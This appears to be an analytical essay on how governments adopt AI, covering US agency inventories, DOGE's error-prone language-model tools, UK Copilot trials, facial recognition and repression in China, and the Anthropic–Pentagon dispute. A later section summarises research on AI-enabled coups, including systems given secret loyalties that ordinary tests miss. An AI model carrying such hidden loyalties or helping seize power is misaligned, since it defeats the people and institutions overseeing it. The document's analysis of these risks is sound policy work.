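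Vaintrob acknowledged that government adoption of AI carries risks. Whoever controls a government's AI systems could alter them or use them to reach private data. Automated military systems might escalate a conflict, and other countries might see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own. More government spending on AI could hasten the development of dangerous models. She also conceded that steady adoption might make officials complacent and lead them to want more automation than they can handle. That last risk weakens her case for starting early, because officials who have used harmless tools for years may be the least careful with a dangerous one.

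### What federal agencies report

Civilian agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI "use cases". A use case can be a chatbot for a whole department or a trial with ten users. Brookings counts 710 use cases in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025.

The true growth was probably slower, because only 21 agencies reported in 2023, against 41 in 2025, and the White House budget office clarified the instructions in between. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) avoids part of this problem by following the same 11 agencies, whose use cases rose from 571 to 1,110 between 2023 and 2024, while the government-wide total tripled. Generative AI, which writes text or makes images, grew ninefold at the 11 agencies, from a very low base.

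Even the size of the latest increase is uncertain. ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026) says that federal AI use cases more than doubled in 2025, while Brookings says they rose by 69%. The two probably started from different 2024 totals, because the government first announced about 1,700 cases and later raised the figure to more than 2,100 as agencies sent in the rest.

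Many of the uses are in sensitive work. The Department of Justice reported 170 that support law enforcement, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reported 166 in health care. Five large agencies account for more than half of the total. The 13 largest average 211 use cases each, while 11 small agencies have 60 in total. Large agencies have more use cases partly because they have more employees. The VA has roughly 370 use cases and more than 400,000 employees, or about one use case per thousand employees. A small agency with five use cases and 500 employees would have ten times that rate. But one VA tool may serve thousands of doctors, so the number of use cases is a poor measure of how much an agency uses AI.

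The inventories show that most of this work is at an early stage. Of the use cases whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60% were pilots or hadn't started. Agencies also follow their own rules loosely. An agency that uses AI as the main basis for an important decision, such as whether someone gets a benefit, must describe its testing, monitoring and appeals. Agencies left out some of that information for more than 85% of such systems already in operation.

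The Pentagon, which the inventories leave out, has a similar problem. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports on a GAO audit of the office responsible for the careful use of military AI. The office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 actions in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April. The council that was supposed to share lessons between the services didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because the staff who organise its meetings were busy writing guidance on generative AI.

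### Did the gap widen?

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI in any part of their business. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) reports that 22% did by the end of July 2026, up four percentage points since January. Figures from before November 2025 aren't comparable because the bureau broadened the question that month. It had previously asked only about using AI to produce goods and services (Federal Reserve, 2026).

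The 22% figure for firms is a poor comparison for the federal government, because all 13 of the largest agencies reported using AI in 2023. By the Census test, they were at 100% before most firms had started. Large employers are a fairer comparison. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms employed 32% of workers. Firms that report using AI may also be doing very little with it. In a Census survey that February, about half of the firms using AI didn't appear to use it for any specified task.

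Surveys of workers are a better measure of how quickly the government has adopted AI. Gallup asks employees in the public and private sectors the same questions, and Makridis's *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* reports the results for the last quarter of 2025.

| | Public sector | Private sector |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI at work at least a few times a year | 43% | 41% |
| Use it daily or several times a week | 21% | 25% |
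| Say their organisation has a clear AI strategy | 37% | 53% |

The public sector was also about level with the private sector in 2024. That spring, 28% of public-sector workers used AI at all, and Gallup's private-sector figure was 26% early that year, according to WCBM's *AI use on the job rising, but fast adoption faces speed bumps*. On this measure, the public sector had no existing gap that the obstacles Vaintrob describes could widen.

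However, this comparison makes government adoption look better than it is, because government work is mostly office work, while the private sector includes shops and factories, where few people sit at a computer. In finance, 40% of employees use AI frequently, almost twice the public-sector share. Gallup's public-sector figures also include state and local government, so they may not reflect federal use. A survey by the consultancy Penta Group suggests that federal policymakers and senior staff use AI more than average. Of the 2,060 surveyed, six in ten said they used AI at least once a day, mostly for background research and writing, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026).

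Vaintrob's forecast therefore looks wrong so far about the share of people using AI, but it may still be right about what agencies can do with it. Federal agencies advertised 318 technical jobs requiring AI skills in 2024. From the start of 2025 until Brookings published its study in April 2026, they advertised only 160 full-time ones. The 2025 cuts to the federal workforce also fell heavily on new employees, who are easier to dismiss, and many AI specialists were new. No survey has tracked this deeper kind of adoption in both sectors long enough to show whether the gap has grown.

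Cost may now slow federal adoption of AI. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's access to their assistants for $1, and Google followed at 47 cents. Such deals are expiring, and ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire* reports that GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, expects federal use to slow significantly over the next eight to ten months as agencies begin to pay for what they use.

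### Fast adoption ordered from above

President Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in January 2025 to cut federal spending, and Elon Musk unofficially led the team at first. DOGE could adopt AI without the usual delays because its staff arrived at agencies with political backing, access to data and a willingness to use ordinary commercial language models immediately.

At the VA, a DOGE software engineer named Sahil Lavingia wrote a program that used a language model to identify contracts the department could do without. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained the code and published its findings in June 2025. The program used an older, cheaper model and gave it only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or a few pages. Its instructions didn't explain what the VA needs to run hospitals. The model also produced false contract values, listing about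 1,100 contracts at $34 million each when some were worth only $35,000. The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts for possible cancellation, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research.

Lavingia told ProPublica that mistakes were certain and that nobody should simply run his code and follow its recommendations. The VA said its staff reviewed the contracts before cancelling any. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, but couldn't establish how much the program had influenced each decision.

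Schneier on Security's *AI in Government*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, describes another tool, the "AI Deregulation Decision Tool," which DOGE planned to use to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the housing department had already used it to make decisions on more than 1,000 sections of regulation in under two weeks. An employee there told the newspaper that the tool had misread the law in several places and wrongly concluded that the rules went beyond what the law allowed.

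A third case concerned grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. Documents in a lawsuit by scholarly associations showed that DOGE staff had given ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked it to say, in under 120 characters, whether each related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion. One of the grants it flagged was for a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labour.

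All three jobs involve searching a large body of documents for items that fit a description, as STARA did with San Francisco's legal code. In San Francisco, lawyers checked the results and elected supervisors had to vote on them. DOGE's questions were also much harder, since a contract doesn't contain the facts that determine whether a hospital can manage without it.

Auditors have learned little about what DOGE did. GAO spent 18 months examining its handling of data, and FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026) reports that four agencies gave incomplete information and two more, including the VA, didn't engage. The audit was about access to data, so it wouldn't have counted AI's mistakes even with full cooperation. The official inventories also omit DOGE's uses of AI. Reporters and plaintiffs found the errors described above, and nobody knows how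 typical they were.

Schneier and Sanders think DOGE saved little money and automated little work successfully. They blame the aims of the people in charge more than the software, and argue that another administration could have used the same technology to shorten the queue for disability benefits. Their essay is an opinion piece by critics of the administration, but the VA case supports part of it. Lavingia's program produced a long list quickly but was a poor tool for finding waste.

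The episode also complicates Vaintrob's advice. She had warned that an administration's new enthusiasm for AI, like a crisis, could set off a rush to adopt it. But she had also listed DOGE among the bodies where faster adoption would do the most good, because it coordinated resources across government. DOGE adopted AI very quickly, and in these cases that made government less reliable.

### How safeguards become obstacles

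Pahlka (2024) thinks officials misunderstand what rules do inside a bureaucracy. She describes a "cascade of rigidity", in which a law starts out flexible but each lower layer of government translates it into stricter instructions, because no one wants to be responsible for leaving something out.

Her main example is FISMA, the federal computer security law. It offers about 300 protective measures, from which a competent team should choose the ones that suit its system. In practice, teams often have to carry out all 300, because several managers and compliance officers must approve the launch, few of them know which measures matter, and each is safer insisting on everything. The work adds months or years and takes time away from testing, which would have made the system more secure.

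Requiring so many approvals is a problem even when every approver is reasonable. Suppose, with invented figures, that eight people must approve a project and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The project then has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of going ahead. If a new AI policy adds four equally strict approvers, the chance falls to 28%.

Pahlka expected AI rules to go the same way. One health official, having heard that AI was risky, told researchers that programs sending data to the agency couldn't use "algorithms", which would rule out most arithmetic. The Biden administration's 2023 order on AI called for public consultation and a right to opt out. Read literally, those requirements could have covered the machines the Postal Service has used to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s. Formal public consultation on a federal rule takes four years on average, by which time any AI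 system involved would be obsolete.

She recommends making government more competent and reducing controls where they get in the way. She compares the usual debate to arguing about a car's safety features while nobody teaches the driver. During the pandemic she worked with California's unemployment agency, where only a handful of the 5,000 employees understood even individual parts of its computer systems, and nobody understood the whole. An agency like that can't tell where AI would help, so it asks its suppliers, who propose a new contract. As a hopeful example she cites Direct File, a free tax-filing service that the Internal Revenue Service built largely with its own staff, and which 90% of surveyed users rated above average or excellent. The Trump administration later withdrew it, so building capacity doesn't protect a service if the government doesn't want it.

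Lewis (2026), in *AI in government*, notes that the Office of Personnel Management keeps federal employees' retirement papers underground in Boyers, Pennsylvania. AI could extract the data from scanned files in seconds, but if someone still has to fetch the paper, retirees will wait almost as long as before, which Lewis calls "faster inefficiency". She adds that agencies often can't keep the money they save and must spend their budgets by a deadline, so even a tool that cuts costs may not free any money for other work.

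Better AI could fix the process as well as speed up one step. An agent might chase the missing form, book the courier and fill in all 300 security checks. Lewis counters that an agent can act only within the permissions an agency gives it, and that security rules and legal responsibility limit those permissions. This argument is persuasive for approvals, since someone has to answer for them. It is less persuasive for paperwork, where much of the delay comes from tedious preparation that current models do well.

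Since 2024, the $1 deals have made access almost free, but most reported uses were still pilots months later, which supports Pahlka and Lewis on one point. Managers seem to matter more than price. Makridis reports that in public-sector organisations that have adopted AI, 65% of employees use it frequently where managers actively encourage them, compared with 37% where support is weak. Encouragement may not explain the whole difference, because keen managers may work in offices where AI is more useful.

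The evidence gives less support to the idea that safeguards mostly become barriers. More than 85% of the important systems that agencies were running in 2025 lacked required information about risk. The same rule can stop a cautious office without affecting a bold one. Vaintrob had warned that agencies short of staff would drop burdensome safeguards, especially in a crisis, so she recommended a few strong ones that are easy to follow. The Pentagon's unfilled posts also support her warning, because safeguards need staff to operate them.

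### What an office assistant delivers

Britain has published better evidence than the United States on what happens when officials get an AI assistant. From October to December 2024, the Government Digital Service ran a trial in which 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts emails, summarises documents and takes meeting notes inside office software. The service reported in June 2025 that participants saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or nearly two weeks a year.

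That figure came from participants' own estimates. People are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help, and they may forget the time they spent correcting a draft. Even if the estimate is exact, 26 minutes is about 6% of a British civil servant's day of 7 hours 24 minutes, so an office that used all the saved time for extra work would handle about 6% more. The break-even example assumed that an office that fully adopted AI could handle six times as much.

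The Department for Business and Trade ran its own trial over the same months with 1,000 licences, and its evaluators watched some people doing set tasks. Those with Copilot summarised reports faster and better than those without. They made slides about seven minutes faster but to a lower standard, and they analysed spreadsheet data more slowly and less accurately. Time savings on emails were very small. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive, though it had collected little data on this. Most users were nevertheless satisfied with Copilot.

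Participants also used Copilot lightly, averaging 72 actions over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. One action a day could save 26 minutes if it wrote up a long meeting, but not if it polished an email. The business department's staff may also have used the assistant less than participants elsewhere, so the two trials' results don't strictly contradict each other.

A later study by the Department for Work and Pensions compared staff who had licences with similar staff who didn't, and estimated that the licences saved 19 minutes a day. This is stronger evidence than a survey of users alone, but it still relies on people's reports of how long tasks took.

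American workers describe something similar. Gallup finds that two in three say AI has improved their productivity, while only 14% of employees in organisations that have adopted it strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done. These results concern assistants that respond to questions, running on models from 2024 and after. Agents that carry out a whole procedure might save far more, but agencies find them the hardest to deploy safely. In a survey sponsored by the software company ServiceNow, 15% of federal technology executives said they had deployed agents.

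### How far behind a lag leaves an agency

Vaintrob's argument about delay can be put in numbers. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every D months, an agency whose tools are L months old has tools that handle tasks shorter than the best by a factor of

2^(L/D).

With a doubling time of four months, a six-month lag leaves tools about 3 times behind, and an 18-month lag about 23 times behind. These gaps depend heavily on the pace of progress. The other two rows use the AI Security Institute's two estimates for cyber tasks.

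| Task length doubles every | Behind after a 6-month lag | Behind after an 18-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 22.6 times |
| 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 14.2 times |
| 8 months | 1.7 times | 4.8 times |

Lags this long are built into federal procedure. Brookings notes that agencies begin preparing a budget 18 months before the financial year starts. A tool that an agency chooses at the start of that process is 18 months old on the first day the agency can spend the money and 30 months old on the last. A subscription can cut the lag to weeks, because the supplier updates the model behind it. But the lag can return suddenly if the government falls out with a supplier. After a dispute over limits on military use, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first time it had done this to an American company.

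If an agency's lag stays constant, the ratio between the length of task the best AI tools can complete and the length its own tools can complete stays the same, but the absolute gap grows. For example, if the best tools can complete 16-hour tasks and that length doubles every four months, an agency 18 months behind has tools that can complete tasks of about 42 minutes, a gap of a little over 15 hours. A year later, the best tools can complete 128-hour tasks and the agency's can complete tasks of nearly six hours. The ratio is still about 23 to one, but the gap is now 122 hours.

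How much the lag matters depends on the job. Checking a retirement file is an hour's work, however capable new models become. In the example, the agency's tools will be able to do that job two months from now. After that, the agency gains nothing on the task from a model that can work alone for a week. The lag delays the savings by 18 months, which is a real loss but doesn't keep growing. Most British departments, for example, will get Consult at least 30 months after the release of GPT-4o, the model it originally used. By the formula, a model that old is about 180 times behind, yet Consult used it to sort consultation responses roughly as consistently as two officials did.

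The ratio matters more when an opponent has newer AI. An inspector using last year's model may miss a tax fraud that a criminal designed with this year's, and a regulator may be unable to follow what an AI company's own agents are doing. For such work, an agency needs the newest models at least as soon as its opponents, which is the reasoning behind early access for cyber defenders. Vaintrob's list of agencies that should adopt first includes those responsible for cybersecurity, export controls and testing AI, as well as the Treasury and the Federal Reserve. An office that handles retirement papers could safely wait much longer, though retirees might want it to adopt sooner.

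## Stronger states and the misuse of state power

The agencies that most need the newest AI are those with opponents, such as tax authorities, intelligence services and the police. They can also do citizens the most harm, so anyone who wants them to adopt AI faster has to consider how they might misuse it.

Two arguments about AI and state power appeal to a symmetry between help and harm, and people often shift from one to the other. The consistency argument is about how strong AI is. If AI can make criminals dangerous, it should also be able to make governments more capable, unless some reason separates the two cases. Optimists use this argument against people who fear misuse. The direction argument is about what a government does with its strength. A government can use the capacity that protects citizens to repress them, so a more capable state is a reason for worry as well as hope.

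### Do criminals and governments gain equally?

The consistency argument is a fair reply to people who imagine criminals with the latest models attacking offices that have no AI. But it doesn't show that the two sides gain equally, because a tool that often fails can be valuable to an attacker and useless to a government office. Mythos Preview completed its attack on AISI's simulated company network in three of its first ten attempts. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. A pensions office has to pay people correctly every month, so it couldn't rely on a tool that works 30% of the time.

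How soon AI helps with a task depends on how much harm a failure does and how easily the user can recognise a success. Some government work resembles the attacker's in both respects. For example, a lawyer can check each provision that STARA finds in a legal code, and a false lead wastes a few minutes. AI will probably help with such work about as soon as it helps criminals. It will help later with work where a mistake can cut off someone's income.

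Governments adopt AI more slowly than criminals, who need nobody's approval to try a new model. But unlike criminals, governments can ask developers for early access, demand data by law, and require companies to refuse suspicious customers. Some crimes also need things that software can't supply. For example, someone who wants to release a virus still has to grow it. In cybersecurity, where the offence-defence balance depends on how fast each side acts, governments' slowness has so far outweighed these advantages. Anyone who expects AI to empower criminals should therefore expect it to help governments in some areas too, but the consistency argument alone doesn't establish how much or how soon.

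### Repression tolerates more mistakes

A repressive government can tolerate more errors in automated monitoring than one that cares about the people it wrongly detains. Suppose, in the earlier formula, that acting on a correct flag brings a gain of 1, acting on a wrong one does a harm of 3, and there are no appeals. A government that counts the harm should act only if more than 75% of its flags are right. If it doesn't care whom it wrongly detains, it counts the harm as zero, and any system that is sometimes right is worth using. Wrongful arrests may even help a repressive government by frightening people who were only thinking of protesting.

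A repressive government can therefore start using a tool before it is reliable enough for a careful government to use. Elected governments can also come to accept unreliable tools when the people harmed have little power, as Australia's did with welfare recipients under Robodebt.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on whether governments buy AI for political control, and whether it works, comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines four sets of records.

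| What they measured | Where the data came from | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Unrest | GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports | 9,267 protests, demands and threats, 2014–2020 |
| Police purchases | The finance ministry's database of government contracts | 28,023 public security contracts with facial-recognition firms |
| New software | Registrations that Chinese law requires | 7,837 facial-recognition firms |
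| Exports | Press releases, news reports and a think tank's bibliography | 176 deals |

One police contract, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, called for a facial-recognition system covering at least 30 million people.

The basic comparison follows each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, over time. Local police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest was higher than usual. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 extra contracts after 18 extra events. The average prefecture had only 2.4 events a quarter, so the result probably depends heavily on a few places with a great deal of unrest. Purchases were only slightly higher before unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then fell back, which suggests that the police were reacting to the unrest.

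Something else, such as a change in the local economy, could still have caused both the protests and the spending. To deal with this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, much as Assunção and colleagues used clouds over the Amazon, because weather affects whether people gather but shouldn't otherwise affect what the police buy. They used a statistical procedure called LASSO to pick the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. On its own, weather didn't predict purchases, which is some reassurance that it affected them only through unrest.

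Unrest caused partly by the weather raised purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The estimate varies with how the procedure randomly splits the data, and the median across 100 splits was 0.24. The effect is still positive, but the published figure is on the high side.

Measuring whether the purchases reduced later protest was harder, because the police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore asked whether protest-friendly weather produced less unrest in prefectures that already had more police AI. With everything in standard deviations, and leaving out the other terms, they found

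unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.23 × weather × AI already bought.

A one-unit improvement in protest weather raises unrest by 0.92 in a prefecture with an average amount of AI, and by 0.69, a quarter less, in a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI. The estimated reduction falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level, but is significant after controlling for population. Where the police had bought AI and high-resolution cameras together, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone had no detectable effect.

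Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, didn't reduce unrest, which makes it less likely that the result just reflects better-run prefectures. But while the weather was close to random, the police chose where to buy, so some unmeasured difference between places could explain part of the pattern. The database also counts only unrest that reached the news, and censorship may have hidden some of it. Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are, so censorship probably isn't the main explanation.

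Firms gained too. Beraja and colleagues followed companies that won their first public security contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years, these firms had produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, and the firms became three times as likely to start exporting. Companies without contracts didn't lose out. But some of the gain may come from the size of the contract. The police suppliers produced 9.8 more products than firms that won other government contracts in places with similar unrest. After controls for firm size and contract value, the difference shrank to 4.0 and was no longer statistically significant. Beraja and colleagues argue that these controls remove part of the effect they want to measure, which is reasonable, since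 a large contract is one way a government helps a firm.

They describe the result as a cycle in which AI strengthens an autocracy and the autocracy's purchases lead to better AI. They don't claim that AI is the main reason China is politically stable, or that repression is the main reason its AI industry has grown.

Local police bought facial recognition within about three months of a protest, while most British departments will have waited more than two and a half years for Consult. The comparison is partly unfair, because the police could buy a finished product and the Incubator had to build one. The three months also cover only the purchase, not the time needed to get the system working. Still, an office has much less to do before using a tool if it doesn't have to prove the tool is fair.

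### The narrow corridor

China's government faced few constraints before it bought any AI, so the study can't show what the same tools would do in a country with independent courts and a free press. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that such countries stay free only while the state and society are roughly equal in power. Bullock and colleagues apply this to AI at least as capable as people, and describe two ways a country could lose that balance. The state could become a "despotic Leviathan" that uses AI to watch and control everyone, or an "absent Leviathan" that loses its legitimacy because private groups with powerful AI can do more than the state can.

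A crude model with invented figures shows how the two failures are related. In it, state power and society's power are each 1, and a country stays free as long as the ratio of the first to the second is from 0.5 to 2.

| State power | Society's power | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Free |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | Still free, with both stronger |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | The state is too strong |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | The state is too weak |

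The weak form of the optimistic claim holds in the second and third rows, because AI has tripled what the state can do. Whether that is good depends on how AI has changed what everyone else can do. A government that adopts AI slowly is less likely to become despotic but more likely to become too weak to govern, so the adoption lag is partly a safeguard.

One difficulty with the model is that "society" isn't one thing. If a few companies or criminal gangs get the powerful AI, the state grows weaker but ordinary citizens don't grow stronger. Citizens may then want a stronger state to protect them. After a series of attacks like those of autumn 2026, a government could move quite quickly from too weak to too strong, with public support.

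Bullock and colleagues expect AI to affect the balance at three levels. Officials may lose the discretion they now use in individual cases, agencies may reorganise around a single system, and the ways citizens influence government may change. They propose remedies including privacy-protecting technology and institutions in which people keep meaningful oversight. They offer no measure of how close a country is to the edge of the corridor, which limits the idea's use as a warning.

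### Governments that need fewer people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) suggest that the balance has held in so many places partly because governments have needed their citizens to work and pay taxes, to serve as soldiers and police officers, and to run courts and offices. That need gave governments practical reasons to educate people and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may give citizens even more influence over the state than elections do, though less visibly.

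They argue that AI could weaken governments' dependence on their people in three areas. If AI does much of the work in the economy, governments can fund themselves by taxing its profits and have less reason to care whether people prosper. If machines do more policing and fighting, a ruler no longer has to worry that officers will refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising. And if AI drafts and interprets the law, the law may become harder for people to understand or use against the state.

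The nearest existing example is the rentier state, whose government relies on income such as oil revenue. It collects little tax, can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and tends to be more independent of its citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and stayed one, which suggests that established institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens that helped to create them.

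The three mechanisms also need very different amounts of AI. The tax mechanism requires machines to do a large share of all paid work, which is a long way off. The police mechanism needs far less. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police forces hired fewer people a year after buying facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. All of this can happen without anyone planning it, since each step can look like sensible administration or a response to a rival country.

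In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider deliberate attempts to seize power. Anyone attempting this has always needed many helpers, some of whom refuse or reveal the plan, but AI could replace them. The paper describes three main dangers.

- A head of state or general could have AI systems built to obey them personally, even against the law.
- A developer or official could give a system a secret loyalty that ordinary tests don't reveal, much like the hidden triggers that worry Shulman.
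- A very small group could have sole use of the most capable systems, and with them an advantage in planning, hacking and weapons design.

They propose that AI systems refuse to help with a coup no matter who gives the order, that outsiders check the systems for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the strongest models. The last proposal conflicts with good practice in cybersecurity, where developers have limited their strongest models to a small group of vetted users. Restricting a model protects against criminals, but it also concentrates power among those with access. Giving access to courts, legislatures and rival agencies would reduce that concentration without releasing the model to the public.

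No one is known to have attempted a coup of this kind, and the argument assumes AI that can replace large numbers of soldiers and officials. But one question it raises, whether a model should be able to refuse its government, has already come up in practice.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's contract terms forbade using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Negotiations over a contract worth up to $200 million broke down early in 2026.

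| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designates the company a supply chain risk |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocks these measures |
| 27 August | Lin rules that the designation was unlawful |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds a parallel designation under a different rule, by two votes to one |

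The government had previously used the label only for foreign adversaries. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) explains that the label required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond. She also noted that, days before calling Anthropic a security threat, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to force it to supply its technology.

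The appeals court in Washington considered the narrower question of whether a company can be a supply chain risk without having a bad motive. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions but held that it can. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would stop it from doing something the military had contracted for. Lin had found that Anthropic had no hidden access to models already running in national security systems, but the majority was concerned about what the company might build into a later version, which that finding doesn't settle.

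The September ruling left the Pentagon free to remove Claude and to bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. It didn't bar the rest of the government from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The Pentagon's principle has some force. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board, so it is odd to rely on a private supplier to protect the public's rights. But "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds. Legislators wrote many surveillance laws when no agency had enough staff to read everyone's messages, and a practice that was rare for lack of staff can stay legal long after AI removes that constraint. Until lawmakers act, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few remaining obstacles to such practices.

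It is a poor one, though. Kulveit and colleagues' refusing soldier is one of thousands, any of whom might object, while a contract term binds a single company. The company can change the term, and the government can switch to a less restrictive supplier. Lin made the same point in March, writing that a Pentagon with genuine security concerns "could just stop using Claude". In practice, stopping took time. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that the military was still using the model in its bombing campaign in Iran. This is a different form of Dickens's worry about dependence, because the government had come to rely on a product whose maker wanted to restrict the government.

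### Quiet failures

Lin could trace the Pentagon's motives because officials had written them down. In an internal memorandum, they cited Anthropic's dealings with the press as the reason for raising its risk level. Government use of AI may leave fewer such records. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that AI can make a government's failures less visible without making them rarer.

The name comes from imperial China, where emperors made the final decisions but saw only what their ministers showed them. In the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs began as messengers who carried military orders. They later decided which reports reached the emperor first, and so which problems he treated as urgent. Niu thinks AI that finds documents, ranks them and drafts decisions can occupy the same position. An official still signs the decision, but approving a polished draft is easier than reconstructing the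 evidence behind it.

To test part of this, Niu used data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. Niu measured digital government with the United Nations' index of online public services, which runs from 0 to 1. Niu measured failure by whether a public database of AI incidents, compiled largely from media reports, recorded any incident in a country in a given year. The analysis compares each country with itself over time.

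| Outcome | Coefficient on the online services index | Standard error | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any incident recorded, linear model | −1.004 | 0.498 | 10 |
| Any incident recorded, logit model (log odds) | −6.337 | 3.190 | 6 |
| Incidents per million people (log) | −0.018 | 0.124 | 10 |

In the linear model, a rise of 0.1 in the index is associated with a 10-percentage-point fall in the chance that the database records an incident. In the logit model, the same rise is associated with a fall of nearly half in the odds. Niu also finds that countries with better education and skills later have more AI specialists, although that estimate is imprecise too.

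These numbers support the theory only weakly. With ten countries, a 95% range for the linear estimate runs from about a 21-point fall to a 1-point rise. The logit model uses only six of them, because the other four either had an incident every year or never had one. The UN publishes its index every two years, so the 80 yearly observations contain less information than they seem to.

Even a precise result wouldn't show that governments conceal failures. Suppose one country has 20 failures and one in ten reaches the press, while another has 10 and one in five does. Both end up with two records. Niu acknowledges that the data can't measure how many failures occur and calls the exercise a "plausibility probe". A larger problem is that the database covers failures of all kinds of AI, including private companies' chatbots and cars, and putting its forms online gives a government no obvious way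 to hide those.

The third row doesn't fit neatly either. If digital administration kept failures out of sight, we would also expect fewer incidents per person, but there is no sign of that. Niu interprets this as a threshold effect, in which digital administration affects whether any failure surfaces at all. The first two results could just as easily be due to chance.

The mechanism is still plausible without the regression. Robodebt lasted as long as it did partly because the tribunal didn't publish its rulings against the method.

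### Giving the overseers the same tools

Nicholas Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins, thinks AI could make government easier to oversee. He wrote both of the hopeful legal papers introduced earlier, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* he describes a "capability-accountability trap", in which governments need experts to deal with complicated technology, but judges, legislators and voters can't follow what the experts do. American law has responded by requiring records, reasons and public comment, which have grown until they are hard to follow too. A recent rule changing one number, the limit on fine particles in the air, took three years, drew 700,000 comments and had a 200-page preamble.

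The Supreme Court has been trying to make government simpler to oversee. In June 2026 it ruled that Congress can't protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo agrees that government has become too hard to understand, but thinks the Court is addressing this by making it less capable. The ruling also leaves fewer officials who can safely refuse to misuse state power, because the president can now dismiss the heads of agencies that once had some independence.

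He would rather make agency decisions easier to understand. A court or congressional committee could use AI to search a huge record, find the assumptions an agency relied on, and test them. He proposes three legal changes to support this.

1. An agency would keep a file on each AI system it uses in decisions, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions.
2. If an update to the system amounts to changing the rule it applies, the agency would have to consult the public again.
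3. Courts would defer to an agency that had audited its AI against set standards, where they once deferred to its expertise.

The second change addresses a problem that subscriptions create. Suppose a supplier replaces the model that screens benefit claims, and approvals fall from 80% to 70%. One in eight people who would have been approved is now refused, although nobody voted to change the rules.

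In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo thinks people should limit AI the way Congress must limit an agency, by giving it an understandable principle to follow rather than simply telling it to govern. Some choices, such as the use of autonomous weapons, may have to stay under close human direction. Agencies must also give their true reasons for a decision and can't invent a justification afterwards. That rule is hard to apply to a language model, because its explanation may not describe how it reached its answer.

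Niu and Caputo both want records of what the AI did that somebody can inspect. Niu wants checking to take more effort, so that officials can't approve drafts without thought, whereas Caputo expects AI to remove most of that effort.

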